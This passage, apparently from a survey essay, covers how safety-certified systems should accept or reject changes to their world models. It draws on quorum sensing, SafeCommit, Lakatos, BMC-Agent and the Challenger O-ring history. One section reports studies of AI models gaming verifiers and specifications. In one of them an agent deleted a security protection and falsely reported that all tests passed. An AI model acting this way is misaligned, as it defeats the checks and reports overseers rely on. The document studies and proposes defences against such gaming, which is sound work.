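He and Yu's remedy is to require evidence from a quorum of independent physical sources before approving an action. For the database, these might be ordinary queries, the separate management connection and a record of which server currently holds the main role. Each reaches the system by a different route, so a single fault is less likely to affect them all. A quorum of k independent sources can tolerate k − 1 faulty ones, so with a quorum of two, an attacker who controls only the management connection can't get an action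 approved.

Adding more AI agents doesn't help in the same way, because agents with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of every pair of agents have correlation ρ, He and Yu calculate that N agents are worth only this many independent ones:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

When ρ is 0.8, five agents provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones, and a thousand provide about as much as 1.25. In this model, discussing the case makes the problem worse because each agent moves towards the group's opinion. The engineers who confirm a witness should therefore count sensors with separate causes of failure rather than agents that have read the data.

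In He and Yu's tests, the full system approved no unsafe actions as long as its assumptions held. They labelled all the benchmarks themselves and have not yet tested the design against hardware faults across several machines.

### Acting only where the plausible worlds agree

A quorum helps establish what happened, but several explanations may still fit the evidence. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) proposes a rule for acting in the meantime. Its controller keeps a set of plausible worlds and takes an action with side effects only if the action is safe in all of them. Otherwise it looks for a check with few side effects that would rule out the worlds where the action is unsafe. If no check is worth running, it waits, asks a person or does nothing. This is like using a union as an interim model, but with more than two candidates.

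One of the paper's examples is an agent whose memory lists a folder as disposable. If the folder has since become a link to shared results, deleting it would destroy other people's work. Asking the agent whether it is sure doesn't establish whether deletion is safe, but checking for a link and looking up the owner might.

Akewar and Ranjan tested the rule in a simulator, with a target of at most 5% unsafe actions. A controller that acted on the single most plausible world was unsafe in 41.2% of episodes. One that required agreement between worlds but could not run checks reduced this to 2.5%, but took no action in 52.8% of episodes. With checks, the controller eventually acted in every episode, and 2.6% of its actions were unsafe. It needed about one check for every two episodes. A strict gate with a safe stop resembles the version without checks, so the results suggest that it could avoid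 much of its inaction where safe checks exist. However, the simulator was a proof of concept, and real systems may have no check that settles the question as clearly.

The guarantee also depends on whether the list of worlds includes the true one. Let α be the chance that the controller discards the true world when it is on the list, and β the chance that it is not on the list. The chance of an unsafe action is then at most β + (1 − β)α. With α at 5% and β at 10%, that is 14.5%. In the main experiment β was zero, because the list always included the true world. In an omission error the true world is missing from the list, so the Akewar and Ranjan rule limits the harm from known alternatives but not from one that nobody thought of, such as the forklift.

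### Letting the channel widen the model but never refine it

The best protection against forgery may be to let the channel add behaviours to the world model but never remove any. Adding behaviours never causes a new policy to be certified, so an attacker who forged every reading could use the channel to have certificates withdrawn, but not to have a dangerous policy certified.

If someone forges a record of braking at 9 m/s² to show that the vehicle can brake later, admitting it through the channel won't change the model. The old model already allows stops that strong, and only a refinement could rule out the weaker ones. A forged record of braking at 2 m/s² would make the vehicle start braking 36 m from obstacles, slowing its work until engineers find the forgery.

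Engineers will usually want to remove some behaviours when they close an exception, because the union is more cautious than the revised model. Under this rule, they must do this outside the channel, with separate evidence. The same applies if they decide the witness was false. An attacker who wanted to hide a real hazard would try to discredit its record, so dismissing a witness should take at least as much independent evidence as confirming one.

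The restriction doesn't protect guarantees that something remains possible, such as an operator's ability to switch the vehicle off. Adding a behaviour can make such a guarantee provable, so a forged record of a working switch could help certify a vehicle whose switch is broken. Reviewers should require these guarantees to hold without the behaviours the channel added.

An attacker can also do harm by forcing a system to be cautious. A forged witness might make the vehicle stop in front of a fire exit, or keep a mine's pump off while the water rises. A series of false alarms might lead staff to ignore or disable the channel. Engineers can stop accepting readings from a sensor once they know somebody has tampered with it, but the first forged reading will still have its effect.

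Requiring a quorum can exclude real evidence, because a hazard may show up on only one sensor. If the channel needs two sources before it acts, an attacker can block a true report from one by disabling the other, and rare events may never qualify. One source should therefore be enough to suspend certificates, and a quorum should be required only for lasting changes. This would cause more false alarms, and nobody has measured how many a working system could tolerate.

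It is also unclear how engineers can show that their sources are independent. He and Yu rely on a signed list, written by people, that assigns each source to a group that could fail together. A camera and a laser scanner may look independent until spray from a wet floor blinds both. The list is therefore another model of the world and can also have omissions.

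## How can a correction be told apart from a loosening?

An exception channel that only widens the world model can't certify new policies, but sooner or later engineers will want to permit more. They then have to decide whether the change is justified. It is tempting to sort changes into honest corrections and suspicious loosenings, but these aren't opposites. A change is a correction if the new model fits the evidence better, and a loosening if it certifies more policies. It can be both, either or neither, as the vehicle's brakes show:

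| Change to the assumed minimum braking | Fits the evidence better? | Certifies more policies? |
|---|---|---|
| Wet floors: from 6 to 4 m/s², after a measured stop at 4 m/s² | Yes | No |
| Dry floors: from 6 to 8 m/s², after 300 measured stops, all above 8 m/s² | Yes | Yes |
| Dry floors: from 6 to 8 m/s², with no tests | No | Yes |
| Wet floors: from 4 to 3 m/s², with no tests | No | No |

The two changes to the dry-floor figure are the same edit and differ only in the evidence behind them, so comparing the old and new models can't tell them apart. An inclusion gate accepts both, since refinement never withdraws a certificate. It rejects both changes to the wet-floor figure.

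The hard question is therefore whether a loosening is warranted. Several tests can help, though each of them misses something.

### What the change permits, and what supports it

Reviewers can start by listing the policies that the change newly permits, C(M′) \ C(M), and those it newly forbids, C(M) \ C(M′). Suppose an engineer submits the earlier mixed update, with its untested 8 m/s² figure for dry floors, under the title "wet-floor correction". The first list shows that the update also permits dry-floor braking points from 9 m up to 12 m.

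This exposes a loosening hidden in a larger update, but it doesn't show whether the new permissions are safe. If policies are more complicated than a single braking point, reviewers may be able to check only a sample, and finding no newly permitted policies in the sample doesn't prove there are none.

Reviewers can also demand a witness against the old model, meaning an observation that the old model ruled out. The wet-floor correction has one, because the old model ruled out a stop at 4 m/s². The untested dry-floor figure has no witness, but neither does the tested one, because the old model already allowed every stop above 8 m/s². A refinement only narrows what the old model allows, so no observation that fits the refinement can contradict the old model. A strict demand for witnesses would therefore block every refinement, including the warranted ones.

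The evidence for a refinement must be that something did not happen when it had a fair chance to. If the 300 dry stops were independent and typical, they show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 such stops are weaker than 8 m/s². That bound is useful, but weaker than the model's "always".

A real witness can also make a change it doesn't support seem credible, so reviewers should require separate evidence for the widening and the refinement in a mixed update.

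### Predicting data the proposer has not seen

An engineer who wants to keep the old braking points could propose a model in which the brakes deliver at least 6 m/s², except last Tuesday in loading bay 3, when they delivered 4. This model allows every recorded stop, so it passes a replay of the witnesses. It also keeps the 15 m braking point certified everywhere else, including on every other wet floor.

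In *Science as Successful Prediction* (1970), the philosopher Imre Lakatos judges such rescues by looking at a series of theories, each of which modifies the last to deal with an anomaly. He calls the series progressive if each new theory predicts unexpected facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating otherwise. The Tuesday exception predicts nothing except the stop that prompted it. The explanation that water reduces the tyres' grip predicts weak stops in other wet places on other days, and engineers can look for them.

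Lakatos objected to only some added assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that an astronomer who finds a planet off its predicted course may reasonably suppose that an unseen body is pulling on it. This assumption protects Newton's theory from refutation, but it also gives astronomers something to search for.

A gate could apply this idea by withholding some measurements from the proposer until the proposal is final. For the dry-floor figure, these might be stops with other loads and at other speeds. A single reliable stop at 7 m/s² would refute the proposal. This test catches figures chosen to suit a particular policy and exceptions written to fit known data. It misses any condition absent from both sets of measurements. If nobody has tested the brakes on a cold morning, the withheld data will agree with the visible data, and both may be misleading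 about how the brakes perform in the cold.

Lakatos's standard needs some adjustment for safety work. He wanted each new theory to predict more than the one before, but widening the range of outcomes a model allows makes it predict less. "At least 4 m/s²" rules out fewer stops than "at least 6 m/s²", and it allows weaker stops without predicting that any will occur. Lakatos would probably have found the wet-floor correction unimpressive on its own, yet accepting it is safe. Successful predictions should be required only for the part of a change that adds permissions.

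He also held that no observation refutes a theory until a better theory is available. Astronomers could keep using Newton's theory for decades although Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit it, because nobody's safety depended on predicting that orbit exactly. But a vehicle that records a weak stop needs to allow a longer braking distance immediately, even if nobody can yet explain the stop.

### Changed meanings and empty proofs

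A change of definition can rescue a claim without improving the model. Lakatos's best-known example is Euler's formula for polyhedra (solids with flat faces): corners − edges + faces = 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cubic hollow inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A defender of the formula can reply that the hollow cube is not a proper polyhedron. If defenders exclude every counterexample this way, the theorem eventually covers only the polyhedra that satisfy the formula, which makes it true but uninformative.

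In the same way, "the vehicle always stops within 12 m" still holds after the wet-floor tests if "stop" now means a stop without wheel slip. Reviewers can catch this by checking the claim under both the old and new definitions. They should also hold the safety specification fixed, which can be difficult when one word covers both a fact and a standard, as "qualified" did in the 2016 backfit appeal. Old definitions can be bad, and Lakatos thought mathematicians improved their concepts by arguing over counterexamples. A better definition is welcome as long as nobody presents it as new evidence about the brakes.

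Checks for vacuous proofs detect contradictory assumptions, but a false assumption can be consistent. The untested 8 m/s² figure passes any vacuity check, and it also passes a check for changed definitions because it uses the same words as before.

### Would the reviewers have accepted the opposite result?

Suppose the evidence for 8 m/s² is five strong stops on one afternoon. Reviewers can imagine that the same sensor had recorded five unexpectedly weak stops instead. If they would have asked for a new sensor and more tests before lowering the figure, they should ask for the same before raising it.

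The test detects reviewers who accept weaker evidence for changes that permit more than for changes that permit less. The opposite double standard is reasonable, since observations can refute a minimum braking figure but never prove it. The test doesn't detect reviewers who are equally careless in both directions.

It also helps to separate the proposer from the judge. An engineer who needs a 10 m braking point to meet a delivery target shouldn't decide how good the brakes are. An independent judge is less likely to want a particular answer but may still share the proposer's assumptions, especially if both trained on the same manual. A judge who sees only the measurements the proposer selected isn't very independent either.

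### A formal version for program code

The closest formal treatment of this problem concerns assumptions about software. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents BMC-Agent, a tool in which AI agents propose assumptions about a program and a bounded model checker tests the code against them. The checker examines every run up to a set length and either finds no violation or returns a counterexample, which is a run with a violation.

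The tool can't check a large program all at once, so it checks one function at a time. Each function has a contract made up of a precondition, which must be true when another part of the program calls the function, and a postcondition, which the function guarantees will be true when it finishes. The tool assumes the precondition is true when it checks the function, so the precondition works like a small world model in which the "world" is the rest of the program.

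One of the paper's examples is a function that reads four bytes of memory from a given address. The agent first proposes the precondition that the address isn't null. The checker finds a counterexample in which fewer than four bytes are readable at that address, so the function reads past the end. The program's callers never supply such an address because they check the length first. The agent therefore tightens the precondition to require four readable bytes, and the checker finds the function safe.

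The function went from failing to passing although nobody changed it. Tightening an assumption loosened what the tool certified, just as raising the assumed braking from 6 to 8 m/s² allows a later braking point to be certified.

The tightened precondition in this example states a condition that the callers already enforce. A different precondition might exclude states that the callers do produce, which would remove real executions, and their bugs, from the check. The counterexample disappears in both cases, and the checker can't distinguish them because it doesn't check the callers.

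Sun and colleagues therefore define when a tightening is admissible. It may add only one clause, either to the precondition of the function under check or to the postcondition of a function that it calls, and it must be:

- **Effective:** the new contract excludes the counterexample that prompted the change.
- **Satisfiable:** the new contract still allows at least one starting state, or at least one result from the called function.
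- **Non-deleting:** every other counterexample either remains possible under the new contract or has itself been judged spurious.
- **Justified:** no observed caller ever violates the new precondition, or, for a postcondition, no valid run of the called function violates it.

They then prove that an admissible change keeps every realizable counterexample and removes any other only if the tool has judged it spurious. A counterexample is realizable if an observed caller can produce its starting state and the called functions can really return the values it contains.

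To prove the lemma, let P be the old precondition and Δ the new clause, each treated as a set of starting states. Let K be the set of states that observed callers can produce. Justification means K ⊆ Δ. A realizable counterexample starts in a state that lies in both K and P, so that state also lies in P ∩ Δ, the new precondition. Nothing else in the check has changed, so the same run still occurs and still goes wrong. The argument for postconditions is the same, with the real results of the called function in place of K. The rest of the lemma restates the non-deleting condition.

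BMC-Agent enforces most of this definition. A proposed clause is effective by construction. The tool can test whether the clause is satisfiable by inserting a claim that is always false and seeing whether the checker can reach it. If the checker can't, the assumptions rule out every run. A solver tests whether the clause is justified by checking it wherever an observed caller uses the function, or at the point where the called function returns.

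The tool does not check the non-deleting condition, because that condition covers counterexamples that the checker never listed. An accepted clause may therefore hide a failure that nobody has seen. The guarantee about realizable counterexamples still holds because it follows from justification alone, but it covers only the callers that the tool observed. Outside software that can also call the four-byte function may pass it a shorter piece of memory and trigger the error that the precondition excluded.

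In a run on 600 functions from an operating system written largely by AI, the tool rejected 95 tightenings over 611 rounds of refinement, about one every six rounds. The count doesn't show how many of the 95 would have hidden a real bug, but it suggests that proposals from a capable AI model need an independent check.

These conditions apply well to the brakes. A policy that brakes 10 m from an obstacle needs at least 7.2 m/s², so under the old dry-floor model it has counterexamples with braking between 6 and 7.2 m/s². Raising the minimum to 8 m/s² is effective because it removes these counterexamples, and satisfiable because stronger stops remain possible. It is justified only if real dry stops are never weaker than 8 m/s². This is the earlier coverage condition applied to one clause, and a refinement gate never checks it.

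A solver can analyze a program's callers but not the condition of a floor, so engineers have to replace that part of the check with measurements, which are never complete. They can still borrow another feature of BMC-Agent, which requires every caller to meet a precondition after strengthening it. Similarly, engineers could require a sensor to confirm that the floor is dry before the vehicle relies on 8 m/s².

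Assuming too little is much safer than assuming too much. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark for machine-checked software repairs, summarises unchanged functions with axioms. If an axiom states less than the function guarantees, a proof may fail, but any proof that succeeds is still correct.

### Can an AI system propose its own corrections?

An AI system could examine far more data than human engineers and notice errors they miss. But if it benefits from having more policies certified, it has a reason to propose convenient assumptions. Several papers from 2026 suggest this is a practical concern.

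*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings where unintended actions could earn a high score. Every model exploited its specification at a non-negligible rate in most of them. Training reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, substantially increased the rate. Countermeasures applied at the time of use reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

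A formal proof checker doesn't remove the incentive. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a language model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The average reward on validation tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum. Tan inspected the outputs for five of those tasks and found that the model was exploiting weak specifications. One specification required only that the answer not be negative, so the model returned 0. Another included a helper function that already computed the answer, so the model called it.

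The verifier was right each time, because the programs did meet their specifications. Five tasks are too few to show how much of the improvement came from such shortcuts. But when Tan trained on harder tasks with better specifications, the reward peaked at 24.7% and then fell to 9.7%. A later version of the training penalised any attempt to change the specification or to write "assume false". That statement makes every claim provable, as contradictory axioms do in a world model.

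Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found something very like the Tuesday exception. They asked models to find a rule that explains why some trains go east, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". Some models instead listed the answers (train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east), and others disguised the list as a rule. A verifier that checked only the given trains accepted both kinds of answer.

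The researchers caught this by renaming the trains and checking the same answer again, since a real rule, unlike a list, still works after the names change. With GPT-5-mini, the number of such shortcuts rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high. In a controlled experiment, training against the simple verifier produced the shortcuts, while training against one that also renamed the trains kept them near zero. The tests used only one kind of puzzle, but the remedy is encouraging because it takes little extra work and needs only the model's output. To test a proposed world model, reviewers could change the dates and bay numbers in the records and see whether the explanation still holds.

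AI systems also write faulty specifications when they have no obvious reason to cheat. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to require pairs of numbers with no common factor but required only that the numbers not both be even, so its specification accepts 3 and 6. *LiveFMBench* (2026) also found specifications that passed a verifier without faithfully describing the task.

One defence is to control what the proposer can see. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on 81% of coding tasks whose tests were altered to contradict the description. In one case, an agent deleted a security protection that the task had told it to preserve, then reported that all tests passed.

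In their system, one agent writes a formal specification from the description and the code, without access to the tests, while another translates the tests separately. The proof assistant Lean then checks whether the two conflict. With GPT-5.6 Sol in every role, the system wrongly cleared 8.1% of the contradictory tasks, compared with 39.8% for a panel of AI judgements. It also returned no verdict more often, on about a third of these tasks.

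The roles were separate even though the same model filled them, because each agent had different information. This suggests that a judge who can't see which result the proposer wants may be more useful than a second AI that can. People are still needed, because Lean can prove that two formal statements conflict, but not that either one means what the original author intended. In a manual audit, 52 of 60 certificates were faithful to their tasks.

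None of these experiments let an AI change the world model behind its own safety proofs, so applying them to that case is an extrapolation. It seems fairly safe, because adding a convenient assumption is often easier than finding a safer policy. An AI's proposals to remove behaviours from the model need more suspicion than its proposals to widen it, and should have to pass tests on data that the AI neither chose nor saw.

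### The Challenger O-rings

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described how NASA and the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had, over several years, come to accept damage to these rings.

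At first, neither organisation expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas eroded one by 0.053 inches (about 1.3 mm). After more damage in 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches. A laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion would still seal, so the flights continued.

The new model of the joint was a correction because it included the possibility of erosion, which had already happened. It also widened the range of outcomes considered possible, which on its own should have made launches harder to approve. Launches remained acceptable because NASA and Thiokol also increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable. A list of the launches newly permitted under the new model, with the old damage standard unchanged, would have separated these two changes.

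In April 1985, a flight produced clear evidence against the 0.090-inch erosion limit. The main O-ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed, and only the backup ring held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, explained that the limit had applied only to rings that sealed. Engineers concluded that a leak check at 100 psi had missed the faulty ring because putty in the joint hid the leak. A check at 200 psi would blow through the putty and reveal such a fault.

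This explanation was better than the Tuesday exception, since it implied that nozzle joints checked at 200 psi would have a working main seal. But gas still got past main O-rings in the nozzle joints of at least three flights that had passed this check. The check also blew holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the rings. The share of flights with nozzle-joint damage was 12% when the check pressure was 50 psi, 56% at 100 psi, and 88% at 200 psi. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested that the failure of the nozzle analysis should also have cast doubt on the similar analysis of the joints between booster segments, the kind of joint that failed on *Challenger*.

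A check for changed meanings would have flagged the word "redundancy". In December 1982 NASA stopped classifying the two rings as redundant because the backup might not seal once the joint had flexed under pressure. The following March it waived its requirement for redundancy. Yet in February 1985 a senior review accepted further damage partly because of "redundancy". A vacuity check would have found nothing, because the assumptions were consistent even though they were wrong.

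The temperature evidence shows most clearly why data selection matters. The night before *Challenger*'s launch, managers looked at the temperatures of only the flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern. With all the flights included, the Presidential Commission found damage on 3 of 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above and on all 4 flights at 63°F (17°C) or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because the dividing line was chosen after the fact. But a laboratory test had already shown that a ring at 50°F failed to regain contact with the metal within ten minutes, and the joint on *Challenger* was at 31°F (about −1°C).

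The managers also seem to have accepted evidence for flying more readily than evidence against it. They used a laboratory result about eroded rings to help justify further launches, but went ahead with a launch despite another result about cold rings. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman, who served on the commission, reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 and management at 1 in 100,000. There had been 24 flights without such a loss, but that would happen about 79% of the time even if the engineers were right, so the record hardly supported the managers' figure. According to Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*, Feynman compared relying on past flights in this way to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

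The proposer and the judge were not separate either. After the failure in the nozzle joint, Mulloy imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight, including *Challenger*'s. The Presidential Commission found that nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference the night before the launch.

Some people reached the right conclusion in time, although these tests are easier to apply in hindsight. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned his managers in writing that the same failure in a joint between segments could kill the crew. He based the warning on the 0.171-inch erosion that others had explained away.
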